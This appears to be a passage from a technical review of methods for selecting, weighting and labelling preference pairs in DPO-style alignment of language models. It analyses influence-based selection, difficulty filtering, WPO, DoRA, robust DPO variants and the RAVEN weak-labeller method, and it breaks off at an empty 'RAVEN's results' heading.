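A step of size 0.01 on pair A lowers the validation loss by about 0.03, while the same step on pair C raises it by 0.02. Pair D has the highest influence, but mainly because its gradient is long. Its direction matches the validation direction less well than A's, and a step on D lowers the second parameter, which a step on the validation pairs would raise.

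With the DPO loss, a pair's gradient includes the σ factor described earlier, which shrinks as the model learns to order the pair correctly. A pair the model has already learned therefore has an influence near zero. Both the factor and the gradient's direction depend on the model, so the same pair can influence another model differently.

### Low, middle and high influence

To find out which pairs are most useful, Zhang and colleagues drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Llama-3.2-1B, on the training pairs for five passes. After each pass, they sorted the pairs by influence, divided them into three equal groups, and continued training on each group separately.

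Low-influence pairs raised the loss on the test pairs and pushed the average reward margin (the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one) below zero. Medium-influence pairs steadily lowered the loss and raised the margin. High-influence pairs lowered the loss at first, but the loss later rose even though the margin kept growing.

The last result is possible because putting a pair in the wrong order raises the loss more than a very large margin lowers it. If two test pairs both have a margin of 0.5, their average loss is 0.474. If the margins become 4 and −2, the average margin doubles to 1, but the average loss rises to 1.07. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model overfits to a few pairs and does worse on the rest. They propose a truncated influence function, which keeps a pair only if its influence lies between a lower and an upper cut-off.

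The formula predicts that low-influence pairs do harm, but it doesn't explain why high-influence pairs do too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is noise in the validation labels, and they prove that noise makes measured influence a less reliable guide to true influence. But if the scores and the noise are normally distributed, pairs with higher measured influence still have higher true influence on average, so noise alone would not make the middle group the best.

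Pair D suggests a simpler reason, which is that influence predicts the effect of one small step, but pairs with long gradients move the model far, including in directions that don't help on the validation set. *CompassDPO* (2026) similarly warns that a few high-influence pairs can dominate DPO training, but it limits their effect instead of removing them. If long gradients are the cause, a lower learning rate or an earlier stop might make the high-influence pairs useful.

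Other methods keep the highest-scoring data. *GradAlign* (2026) does this for reinforcement learning, training on the data whose gradients best match those of a small validation set. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) favours pairs whose DPO update aligns strongly with an estimate of the update that would most improve the model's usefulness.

### How much the value depends on the model

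Zhang and colleagues found that their method selected different pairs for different models, and that the selections overlapped more between models of the same family. The scores therefore differ between models, but this doesn't show that pairs that are good for one model would harm another.

A comparison with GPT-4's ratings comes closer, because those ratings select the same pairs for every model. On Vicuna-Bench, a set of 80 questions, training on GPT-4's selection instead of all the data raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate from 73.75 to 80.31 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 62.14 to 52.19. Each figure has a standard error of around five points because there are so few questions. On the 805 AlpacaEval prompts, the same selection helped Llama by 2.7 points and made no difference to Qwen.

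A pair's value depends partly on the model, but other evidence suggests that much of it carries over between models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and found that they learned to identify the better response in the same test pairs in a similar order. When the researchers used a 3-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a 7-billion-parameter one, the larger model still benefited, though slightly less than from its own ranking.

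### Two cheaper scores

Computing exact influence for the 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model by current standards. Zhang and colleagues instead use two scores that need no gradients.

The first is the loss difference:

loss difference = loss of the pair under the current model − loss under an auxiliary model

The auxiliary model is a copy trained on the validation pairs. If that training were a single small step, the loss difference would be proportional to influence. In the example, a step of 0.01 in the validation direction (2, 1) lowers pair A's loss by about 0.03, and a step on pair A lowers the validation loss by the same amount. But the auxiliary model trains on the whole validation set, so the loss difference is only approximately proportional to influence.

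The second score is the pair's implicit reward margin, the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss. Computing it requires no validation data. Zhang and colleagues reason that if the model already favours the chosen response over the rejected one more strongly than the reference model does, the pair probably agrees with the general direction of the preferences.

The loss difference's correlation with influence reached 0.77 on the Qwen model. The margin's correlation reached 0.67 on the Llama model but fell to 0.06 by the fifth pass through the data. This is expected, because a large margin later in training means that the model has learned the pair and the pair has little influence left, so the margin is useful only early in training.

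The final method, LossDiff-IRM, keeps the pairs that fall in the middle range of both scores. After one pass of training, its selection overlapped with the exact one by 77% to 78%, compared with 67% to 70% for either score alone. (Two random selections of 60% of the data would overlap by 60%.)

Scoring the 5,000 pairs took five minutes instead of ten hours. The five minutes include running the two models on the pairs but not training the auxiliary model.

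### Results with about half the data

For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues split UltraFeedback into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs. They trained five models with DPO and with SLiC, the older method mentioned earlier, and had other language models compare the answers with those from before preference training. These are the AlpacaEval win rates after DPO:

| Model | All pairs | Random pairs | Reward model's choice | LossDiff-IRM |
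|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

The three selections for each model contain the same number of pairs, between 52% and 64% of the data.

Zhang and colleagues report an average gain in win rate of 13.58% over training on all pairs. This is a relative change, not a difference in percentage points. On AlpacaEval, for instance, Llama's rise from 78.4 to 87.1 is 8.7 points, or 11%. Averaged over all models, test sets and both training methods, the gain is about 9 points. (The text also gives Qwen a gain of 15.14% with DPO, but the table of results implies 11.2%.)

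A gain of 9 points is still large, and the comparison with random pairs shows that it does not come from training on less data. It does not come from the extra validation pairs either, since adding them to the training data did not help. But the researchers tuned the cut-offs, which may have inflated the gain. They also call the win rates length-controlled, although the control they describe is an instruction to the judge to ignore length.

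The method does not save computation overall. It trains once on all the pairs, then trains the auxiliary model, then trains twice on the selected pairs. With 64% of the data selected, this takes about 124,000 training examples, compared with 98,000 for two passes over all the pairs.

LossDiff-IRM, which uses only existing pairs, also scored higher than a method that uses new data. In that method, RS-DPO, the model writes new responses and a reward model picks the pairs. Averaged over four test sets, LossDiff-IRM scored 86.6 for Llama and 68.7 for Qwen, while RS-DPO scored 81.4 and 68.0.

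Llama won 61% of AlpacaEval comparisons against its starting version after training only on the pairs LossDiff-IRM had dropped. Most of these pairs therefore seem to have been less useful than the ones it kept, rather than harmful.

### When the validation pairs are missing

Influence measures how much a pair helps on the validation set. If a developer wants to reuse old chat data for a medical assistant, the validation pairs should be about medicine, but the developer may not have such pairs. If the validation pairs came from the old dataset instead, the method would select data that teach the old preferences well. In the two-parameter example, if the true target were (−1, 1), pair A's influence would fall from 3 to 0 and pair C's would rise from −2 to 1.

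Zhang and colleagues did not test this case. They took both the training and validation pairs from UltraFeedback, and only the test prompts came from elsewhere. Adding 10,000 pairs from another dataset to the validation set made no consistent difference, but more than half of that set was still from UltraFeedback.

They also reversed some of the validation labels. With 40% reversed, Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 87.1 to 80.4, still above the 78.4 from training on all pairs. The method can therefore tolerate labeling errors, but as with TIS-DPO, this does not show that it would tolerate preference shift.

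Selecting pairs by implicit reward margin alone requires no validation set, but it did not help the two larger models. It gave AlpacaEval win rates of 77.3 for Llama and 63.9 for Qwen, about the same as or slightly worse than using all the data, so most of the benefit for these models depended on validation pairs. It did improve the three Pythia models, by 5 to 9 points.

A developer who has enough target pairs for validation could also train on them directly. Qwen scored 67.8 on AlpacaEval when trained on the 12,227 validation pairs alone, compared with 63.9 when trained on four times as many training pairs. Llama scored 73.3 with the validation pairs alone, which was worse than its result with the larger training set. Selection is most attractive when the target set is too small for training but large enough to give a reliable direction. The experiments do not establish how small the target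 set can be and still give one.

### Pairs that are too difficult

Gao and colleagues select data without a separate target set. They split a dataset in half, train a model with DPO on one half, and measure its loss on each pair in the other half. They repeat this with different splits and call a pair difficult if its average loss is high. The DPO loss falls as the implicit reward margin rises, so a difficult pair has a small or negative margin under a model not trained on it.

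Models trained on pairs in order from easy to difficult improved and then got worse, so the Selective DPO method drops the difficult pairs. Using the easiest half of UltraFeedback instead of all of it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so the gain came from leaving out the difficult ones.

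Wrong labels seem to explain little of the drop in performance from training on difficult pairs. When Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs, performance still fell. This rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong, because if a third were wrong, reversing them all would leave two thirds wrong. But correcting labels with a reward model also helped very little, raising Mistral's score from 15.1 to 15.4.

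Gao and colleagues argue instead that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. In tests with a smaller dataset, the best share of data to keep rose from 64% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 81% for one with 14 billion. The trend fits their explanation, but the evidence comes from three model sizes and from curves fitted to scattered results.

A pair can have a high loss because few other pairs resemble it, not only because the model lacks capacity. In a dataset that is mostly about coding, a clear medical pair could look difficult because the other half of the data taught the model little about medicine. If medicine is the developer's target, dropping difficult pairs would remove the most relevant data.

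Difficult pairs may also be useful with a different loss. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a pair as difficult if a judge gave its two responses similar ratings. In UltraFeedback, DPO worked worse on these pairs than on pairs with a wide gap in ratings. But results improved when they ran DPO on the other pairs and then trained the model to imitate the chosen responses in the difficult ones. This makes sense because two good responses give DPO little to compare, while either may be worth imitating.

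### DEFT and words the model does not expect

Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *DEFT*, keep the data that fit the model's current predictions least well. DEFT first counts how often each token appears in a dataset's chosen and rejected responses and subtracts one frequency from the other. A token that makes up 0.3% of the chosen text and 0.1% of the rejected text gets a weight of 0.002. Each example then gets a score called the distribution reward:

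distribution reward = sum over all tokens of (weight × the model's average log-probability for the token)

Suppose only two words matter, "sorry" with a weight of 0.002 and "busy" with a weight of −0.001. If their log-probabilities, averaged over the positions in the response, are −6 and −9 in one example, the distribution reward is −0.012 + 0.009 = −0.003. If the averages are −9 and −6 in a second example, the reward is −0.018 + 0.006 = −0.012. DEFT is more likely to keep the second example, because there the model assigns lower probability to the words found in the responses that the judges preferred. It keeps the 5% of examples with the lowest distribution rewards and also adds the reward to the training objective.

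Zhu and colleagues tested DEFT on HH-RLHF, the old dataset on which Selective Preference Optimization had slightly improved a model by training on selected tokens. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and scored its answers with a separate reward model. DEFT raised the average score from 57.7 to 61.6 with DPO, and from 70.6 to 72.7 on a version of the data with added ChatGPT responses. On that version, selecting the data without changing the objective gave 72.4, so selection accounts for most of the gain. Training time fell from about 49 hours to just over 3.

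The researchers compared DEFT's selection with two other selection methods but not with a random 5%, so it is unclear how much these particular examples help. The effect on general ability is also hard to interpret. DEFT with DPO scored 7.53 on MT-Bench, compared with 5.55 for DPO alone, but DEFT with PRO, another training method, scored only 5.54 after training on examples selected the same way.

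### Whether the rules conflict

Some of these rules use different measures and are compatible, but two are almost exactly opposite. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward margins, including negative ones, because they argue that such pairs have the largest gradients. But they take the margins from another model that has already gone through preference training. When training starts, every pair has the same σ factor of one half in the model being trained, so the argument does not apply at that point.

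In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) avoid both extremes by using the difference between the reference model's average log-probabilities per token for the chosen and rejected responses. They divided HH-RLHF into five groups by the size of this difference, counting positive differences more heavily. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the group closest to zero lowered its score on general benchmarks by 0.08 points and raised its accuracy at predicting preferences by 3.33 points. Training on the most extreme group lowered the benchmark score by 3.48 points and raised accuracy by only 1.75 points.

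| Method | What it measures | Pairs it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Loss difference and implicit reward margin | The middle 52% to 64% |
| Gao and colleagues | Loss under models trained on other pairs | The easiest 50% of UltraFeedback |
| Qi and colleagues | Implicit reward margin under another model | The smallest 10% |
| Kim, Lian and colleagues | Reference model's log-probability difference, length and vocabulary | The 5% with the lowest combined risk |
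| Zhu and colleagues | Fit between the model's predictions and typical chosen words | The lowest 5% |

The first two rules mostly agree. If both used the same margins, Gao and colleagues' rule would keep every pair with a margin above the median, and Zhang and colleagues' usual cut-offs would drop the top and bottom tenth. Four fifths of the pairs that the first rule keeps would also pass the second.

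Gao and colleagues' findings do conflict with Qi and colleagues', but the evidence for keeping pairs with small margins is weaker. On four datasets, Qi and colleagues' selection beat a random 10% by 0.9 to 1.3 points on AlpacaEval 2, about one standard error each time. It beat Selective DPO, which keeps the easiest pairs, by 1.3 to 3.1 points. But Selective DPO was limited to 10% of the data in that comparison, and Gao and colleagues had found that keeping too few pairs leaves only the simplest ones. On UltraFeedback, where Selective DPO made its large gains, Qi and colleagues' selection only matched training on all the data (18.41 against 18.44).

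The right choice may therefore depend on how many pairs a developer can use and why some of them are difficult. A pair can have a small margin because its label is wrong, its two responses are almost equally good, its subject is rare, or it reflects a preference the model has not yet learned. Only the last two kinds are likely to be worth keeping, and the margin does not show which pairs these are.

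This matters most for out-of-distribution data, where unfamiliar subjects and different annotators would each produce small margins. Keeping the easy pairs would favour preferences the model already has, while keeping the difficult ones would favour whatever differs most from them, good or bad. The experiments on HH-RLHF do not settle which is better, because both groups measured alignment on HH-RLHF test data. The experiments show how to learn an old dataset's preferences efficiently, but not how to find which of its pairs would help with a different target.

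## Weighting pairs by closeness to a target distribution

Dropping a pair is the extreme case of giving it less weight. Some methods keep every pair and multiply its loss by a number that grows as the responses get closer to a target distribution. The target differs between methods. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) favours responses that the model in training might have written itself, while DoRA (Distribution-aware optimization for Robust Alignment) favours responses that resemble the ones people preferred. For the student learning to write emails, WPO would give more weight to pairs that look like the student's own drafts, and DoRA to pairs that look like emails professors have liked.

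### Closeness to the current policy

In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) multiply each pair's DPO loss by π(y⁺) × π(y⁻), the product of the current policy's probabilities for the two responses. They motivate this with a thought experiment in which the policy writes two responses to a prompt from an old dataset, and the pair is kept, with its label, only if the dataset contains that pair. After endless repetitions, each pair would appear in proportion to the product, so weighting the loss has the same effect as running the procedure. Training treats these loss weights as constants because, as *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) points out, the model could otherwise reduce its loss by changing them.

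Such products are tiny and vary enormously, so WPO uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities instead. It also adjusts for how uncertain the policy is at each position. If p is a token's probability and S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens, the weight of a response is

w = exp( average over its tokens of log(p/S) )

and the weight of a pair is the product of its two responses' weights. S is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. Where ten words are equally likely, S is 0.1, so each of them has a ratio of 1. Where one word has a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, S is 0.82, and the less likely word has a ratio of only 0.12. The adjustment therefore separates a strange word from an ordinary one that had many alternatives, which ConfPO's rule cannot do.

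These are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback, with standard deviations over five runs:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama-3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO | 20.6 ± 0.7 | 28.2 ± 0.5 |
| WPO | 24.4 ± 1.4 | 33.8 ± 1.3 |

The gains are clear, and the adjustment matters, since Mistral reached only 22.0 without it. But Llama scored lower on GSM8K with WPO (72.0) than with DPO (74.7). New data helped far more than weighting. Ordinary DPO reached 37.9 and 44.2 when trained on pairs that combined the model's own responses with GPT-4 Turbo's, although GPT-4 Turbo also judged both those pairs and the test.

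WPO does not really turn old data into on-policy data. Suppose the policy is equally likely to write any of a thousand formal and a thousand casual emails, but 90% of the emails in a small dataset are formal because its source was more likely to write them. Every pair gets the same weight, so the weighted data are still 90% formal. A true importance weight would also divide by the source's probability of writing each response. WPO weakens the correction further by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If two 200-token responses have mean token probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, their unadjusted weights differ by a factor of 8/7, although the policy is about 400 billion times more likely to write the first.

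Another experiment suggests a better explanation for the gains, which is that lowering the probability of a bad response is most useful if the model might write it. Weighting pairs by the rejected response alone worked about as well as WPO, while weighting them by the chosen response alone did worse than DPO in most settings. A good response can be worth learning even if the model would never have written it. Pan and colleagues, for example, successfully combined other models' best responses with rejected responses from the policy.

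The weights may also limit how far training lowers the probability of a rejected response, because a pair's weight falls as its rejected response becomes less likely. This could explain why DPO's performance dropped sharply after two passes through the data, while WPO's held steady over five.

### Ratios to a recent version of the policy

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adds probability ratios to DPO for a different purpose. The method, P²O, saves a snapshot of the policy before each batch and then takes three training steps on that batch. It multiplies each response's implicit reward by the ratio of the current policy's probability for that response to the snapshot's. It computes the margin between the preferred and rejected responses' rewards twice, once with these ratios and once with the ratios clipped to between 0.85 and 1.15, and uses the smaller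 margin.

At the snapshot every ratio is 1, no matter who wrote the response. The ratios therefore measure how fast the policy is moving, not how far the data are from it. The limits are narrow for text because, in a 100-token response, an average rise of 0.14% in each token's probability is enough to reach 1.15.

Liu and colleagues claim that a pair beyond the limit stops affecting the model. Their gradient formula contradicts this, because the implicit reward also depends on the policy and still contributes a gradient when the ratio is fixed at 1.15.

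The experiments are small, with 400 training pairs, 100 test pairs and models of up to one billion parameters. On HH-RLHF, P²O's accuracy at ordering test pairs was 4 to 8 percentage points higher than DPO's, but each accuracy has a standard error of about 5 points. On a third dataset, Orca, P²O did worse than DPO with two of the three models. Removing the clipping increased divergence from the reference model, from about 0.8 to 61. DPO, which has no ratios to clip, reached 1.1, so the clipping mostly controls a problem that the ratios create.

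### Closeness to human-preferred responses

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts*, designed DoRA for datasets that mix human-preferred responses with machine-written ones. They define a mixture response shift as a case where the responses to each prompt follow

P = αQ₀ + β₁Q₁ + β₂Q₂ + …

Here Q₀ is the target distribution of responses that people prefer, and the other Qs are distributions of responses from other sources. The shares α, β₁, β₂ and so on add up to 1. If every prompt has one human-preferred response and three from other sources, α is 0.25.

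To estimate how close a response is to the target, DoRA trains a classifier to tell target responses from others. Let c be the probability it gives that a response came from the target. With equal numbers of responses from Q₀ and Q₁, the best possible classifier outputs

c = Q₀(y) / (Q₀(y) + Q₁(y))

which gives c/(1 − c) = Q₀(y)/Q₁(y). This is the importance weight, and the classifier supplies it without anyone knowing either probability. That is a great advantage for old datasets, which usually store only text.

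A response with c = 0.5 is equally likely under both distributions and gets a weight of 1. At c = 0.9 the weight is 9, and at c = 0.999 it is 999, so a slightly overconfident classifier could let a few examples dominate training. DoRA therefore adds 1/n to the denominator, where n is the number of responses per prompt. Leaving out the corrections for the sources' sizes and shares, the weight becomes c/(1 − c + 1/n), which cannot exceed n:

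| c | Original weight | Bounded, 2 responses | Bounded, 4 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50 | 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.9/(0.1 + 0.5) = 1.50 | 0.9/(0.1 + 0.25) = 2.57 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 1.94 | 3.81 |

The drawback is a weaker correction. With two responses per prompt, a response with c = 0.9 counts three times as much as one with c = 0.5, whereas under the importance weights it would count nine times as much. DoRA then averages the weights of all the responses to a prompt to get that example's calibration factor.

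### Training for the worst nearby distribution

DoRA combines these factors with distributionally robust optimization (DRO). Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the dataset. DRO instead minimises the average loss on whichever distribution has the highest average loss within a certain KL divergence of the dataset. This worst-case distribution multiplies each example's weight by e^(loss/λ), where a smaller λ allows a larger shift. If a model does badly on the few medical pairs in a dataset, DRO gives those pairs more weight.

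A mislabelled pair also tends to have a high loss, so DRO can end up chasing errors. DoRA multiplies each loss by the calibration factor before applying the exponential:

DoRA loss = λ log( average of e^(factor × loss/λ) )

Suppose three pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 3.0, and the third is a bad example. With λ = 1, the methods divide the weight on the pairs' gradients as follows. (The last row is a method described below.)

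| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| DRO | 5% | 7% | 87% |
| DoRA with factors of 1, 1 and 0.2 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| Dr. DPO | 56% | 41% | 3% |

DoRA limits the influence of a bad pair only if the classifier gives that pair a low factor. This should happen when both responses look unlike the target distribution. But the classifier has no obvious way to detect that two good responses are in the wrong order. If one classifier scores both responses and the sources have equal shares, swapping the preferred and rejected labels doesn't change the factor.

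Two older methods deal with wrong labels directly. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a known share ε of the labels is reversed at random. Their Robust DPO uses the loss

( (1 − ε) × loss with the given label − ε × loss with the reversed label ) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a pair's loss is 0.20 with the correct label and 1.71 with the wrong one. The corrected loss is 0.01 if the dataset has the right label and 1.90 if it has the wrong one. Since 90% of labels are right, the corrected loss averages 0.20, the same as with clean data. Developers have to choose ε by trying several values.

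*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) instead weights each pair by e^(−loss/β′), with β′ usually set to 1. It presents this method, Dr. DPO, as a form of DRO. DRO usually gives more weight to pairs with a high loss, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains, but Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the policy already orders correctly. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also derives this effect from Dr. DPO's loss.

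When Wu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in HH-RLHF, the share of test pairs that a Pythia model ordered correctly fell from 63.6% to 55.2% when trained with DPO and from 66.2% to 58.8% with Dr. DPO. But Dr. DPO's win rate rose from 56.7% to 61.7% with the corrupted labels, which resistance to noise cannot explain.

Neither method was designed for preference shift, and Dr. DPO gives little weight to any preference the model has not yet learned.

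Other versions of robust DPO address preference shift by changing which distributions count as nearby. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) focuses on users whose preferences differ by region, language or period. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps the mix of pairs fixed and assumes the worst case for how strongly judges preferred one response to the other. *TPO* (2026) combines shifts between groups, prompts and preferences in one objective. With a KL limit on the dataset, as in DoRA, a method can only reweight pairs the dataset already contains.

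### Results with DoRA

Zhu and colleagues compared the methods on the original HH-RLHF pairs. GPT-4o judged whether each model's answer or the dataset's chosen response was more helpful, on 400 test prompts, with ties allowed:

| Method | Mistral-7B wins | Mistral-7B losses | Llama-8B wins | Llama-8B losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.8 ± 1.8 | 23.5 ± 1.8 | 72.9 ± 1.0 | 23.7 ± 1.7 |
| Robust DPO | 77.8 ± 2.2 | 20.0 ± 2.1 | 74.2 ± 1.4 | 22.9 ± 1.2 |
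| Dr. DPO | 75.2 ± 1.6 | 22.4 ± 1.6 | 73.0 ± 1.4 | 24.3 ± 0.7 |
| DPO with DoRA | 75.4 ± 1.6 | 21.4 ± 1.5 | 75.4 ± 0.9 | 20.9 ± 0.7 |

DoRA leads on Llama, where it gains 2.5 points over DPO. On Mistral it gains only 0.6 points, well within the error ranges, and Robust DPO, a simple correction for random label errors, does better on both measures. The paper's claim that DoRA had the lowest loss rates therefore holds only for Llama. These results do not show that weighting pairs by closeness to a target distribution is more useful than correcting for random label errors.

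The researchers consider a second setting more realistic. They added two responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct to each pair and trained with three methods that can rank a list of four: a listwise version of DPO, RRHF, and LIRE, which weights responses by their rewards. These are the win rates without and with DoRA:

| Method | HH-RLHF, Mistral | HH-RLHF, Llama | Summaries, Mistral | Summaries, Llama |
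|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listwise DPO | 75.0 → 78.0 | 81.0 → 82.5 | 53.3 → 55.3 | 54.5 → 59.0 |
| RRHF | 76.5 → 79.8 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 70.0 → 72.0 | 70.8 → 74.0 |
| LIRE | 72.8 → 84.0 | 82.0 → 84.5 | 82.5 → 81.0 | 82.5 → 83.8 |

Eleven of the twelve win rates rose. Excluding LIRE's 11.2-point gain, the average change was about 2 points, roughly the standard error of a single win rate measured on 400 prompts. The consistent direction of the changes is better evidence of improvement than any single gain.

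Zhu and colleagues also tested the two parts of DoRA separately. With LIRE on HH-RLHF, DRO alone lowered the win rate from 72.8 to 65.0, while the calibration factors alone raised it to 80.8. The drop with DRO fits the concern about chasing bad examples. With RRHF on summaries, however, DRO alone gave 52.8 and the factors alone 48.3, compared with 70.0 for neither and 72.0 for both. It is hard to see why two changes that each lowered the result by about 20 points would improve it when combined, so some other setting may have differed between these runs.

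### What the classifier measures

The case for DoRA assumes that the classifier can identify a response's source, but Zhu and colleagues trained it to separate the dataset's chosen responses (the target) from all others. Language models wrote both responses in each original HH-RLHF pair, so from these pairs the classifier mainly learns what the annotators liked. It is in effect a small reward model that scores one response at a time, and its output would reproduce the annotators' biases.

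In the longer lists, responses from Mistral-7B-Instruct always count as "other", even when they are better than the chosen response. The classifier can therefore succeed by recognising Mistral's style, which is another case of generator bias. A model trained with such weights could learn to imitate the style of HH-RLHF's older models.

One of the paper's examples shows the risk. When asked how to make pizza dough, the model trained with LIRE lists flour, salt, yeast, water and oil. The dataset's preferred answer is short and leaves out the yeast. With DoRA added, the model's answer also becomes shorter and leaves out the yeast, although it still says to let the dough rise. Zhu and colleagues present the shorter answers as evidence of better alignment with the target. They also report that the classifier gives higher scores to DoRA's high-reward answers, but these scores are not independent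 evidence because the same kind of classifier supplied the training weights.

Two further runs would help show what the weights contribute. In the first, the weights would be shuffled among the pairs to test whether it matters which pairs get the large ones. In the second, an ordinary reward model would replace the classifier. If the reward model did as well, the gains would come from favouring better responses, and the theory about distributions would add little.

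On UltraFeedback, where the target is a mixture of many generators, DoRA slightly lowered listwise DPO's length-controlled win rate, from 18.8 to 18.3. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this mixture made the classifier less effective. LIRE still improved, from 28.7 to 31.3.

Even with a perfect classifier, a developer would still have to decide which responses should be close to the target. Pan and colleagues' formula implies that DPO would learn nothing if the chosen and rejected responses both followed the human-preferred distribution, so the rejected responses have to differ from the target. WPO's results suggest that they should be responses the policy is likely to write. A developer could therefore weight rejected responses by their closeness to the policy and chosen responses by their quality, though neither paper tests this combination.

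## Labels from a weaker model on unfamiliar data

The weighting methods above require labelled pairs. A developer with new pairs and no annotators can train a small model on an older labelled dataset, then use it to label the new pairs for a larger model. Labelling is harder when the new pairs differ from the old ones, because the small model must apply the annotators' standards to cases they never judged.

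In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained weak labellers on helpfulness pairs and had them label harmlessness pairs. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) had the labellers label familiar pairs, then tested the larger models on datasets that neither the labellers nor the larger models had seen.

### Performance gap recovered

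Both groups report a measure called performance gap recovered. It compares the strong model trained on weak labels (the student) with the weak labeller and with a strong model trained on true labels (the ceiling):

performance gap recovered = (student − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

At 0% the student is no better than its labeller, and at 100% it does as well as it would with true labels. The measure breaks down when the labeller is already almost as good as the ceiling, as these invented accuracies show:

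| Labeller | Student | Ceiling | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60.0 | 64.0 | 70.0 | 40% |
| 80.0 | 81.5 | 80.1 | 1,500% |
| 80.0 | 78.5 | 80.1 | −1,500% |

The student in the second row gained only 1.5 points, but dividing that by 0.1 gives 1,500%. If the ceiling were 81.0, the same gain would be 150%, so a little noise in the ceiling can change the figure tenfold.

### Why weak models disagree more on unfamiliar data

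Training data determine how a model treats similar inputs but constrain it much less on unfamiliar ones. Suppose the better response in most helpfulness pairs is both more detailed and more polite. One labeller may learn to rely on detail and another on politeness, and they will still agree on almost every such pair. Now suppose a user asks how to break into a professor's email account, and one response gives detailed instructions while the other politely refuses. The two labellers will disagree, even though they fit the training data equally well.

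Jeon and colleagues found that image classifiers differing mainly in their random seeds diverged in accuracy on unfamiliar data. On familiar data, their accuracies stayed within about two points of a common value. On photographs from unfamiliar wildlife cameras, the standard deviation of their accuracies was 6.6 points. But the study's text classifiers barely varied on product reviews by unfamiliar writers, with a standard deviation below 0.1 points, so a change of dataset does not always make weak models diverge.

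### How RAVEN weights its labellers

If some labellers cope better than others, a developer would like to trust those more without knowing the true labels. RAVEN, the method that Jeon and colleagues propose, learns a weight for each labeller while it trains the strong model:

1. Collect every labeller's prediction for every example.
2. Train the strong model only on examples where all the labellers agree, giving each labeller the same weight.
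3. Bring in the remaining examples. At each step, adjust the strong model to fit the weighted average of the predictions, and adjust the weights so that this average fits the strong model.

Without the second step, the strong model would start with poor predictions, and the easiest way to lower the loss would be to favour whichever labeller happened to resemble them. Unanimous labels are also more often right. If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 37% of yes-or-no examples and are right on 93% of those.

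The procedure does not measure accuracy directly. Jeon and colleagues argue that the best labeller gets the largest weight because the strong model first learns the labellers' average, and the best labeller tends to be closest to it. In their image experiments, the best labeller usually did get the largest weight.

The argument depends on the labellers making different mistakes. Suppose labeller A is right 70% of the time, and B and C are each right 60% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, A agrees with the majority on 78% of pairs, and B and C on 76% each. If B and C always make the same mistakes, they form the majority on every pair, and A agrees with it on only 54%. RAVEN would then tend to favour the two worse labellers. Labellers all trained on helpfulness pairs could easily share a mistake, such as preferring detailed instructions for a harmful request.

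Preference training needs a further change, because the weights do not appear in the DPO loss and so cannot learn from it. Jeon and colleagues replace the constant β with two numbers that depend on the labellers:

loss = −log σ( p × log(π(y⁺)/ref(y⁺)) − (1 − p) × log(π(y⁻)/ref(y⁻)) )

Here p is the probability, according to the weighted labellers, that y⁺ is the better response. In the first section's DPO example, the log-probability of the chosen response rose by 2 and that of the rejected one fell by 3. The quantity inside σ is then 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 with p = 0.8, and 1.0 + 1.5 = 2.5 with p = 0.5. The loss is therefore lower at p = 0.5, even though the policy has learned the label correctly.

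This loss generally favours a higher p when the total log-probability of the two responses has risen, and a lower p when it has fallen. The change in this total doesn't indicate whether the label is right, so the explanation of how RAVEN finds the best labeller applies to classification but not to preference training.

### RAVEN's results

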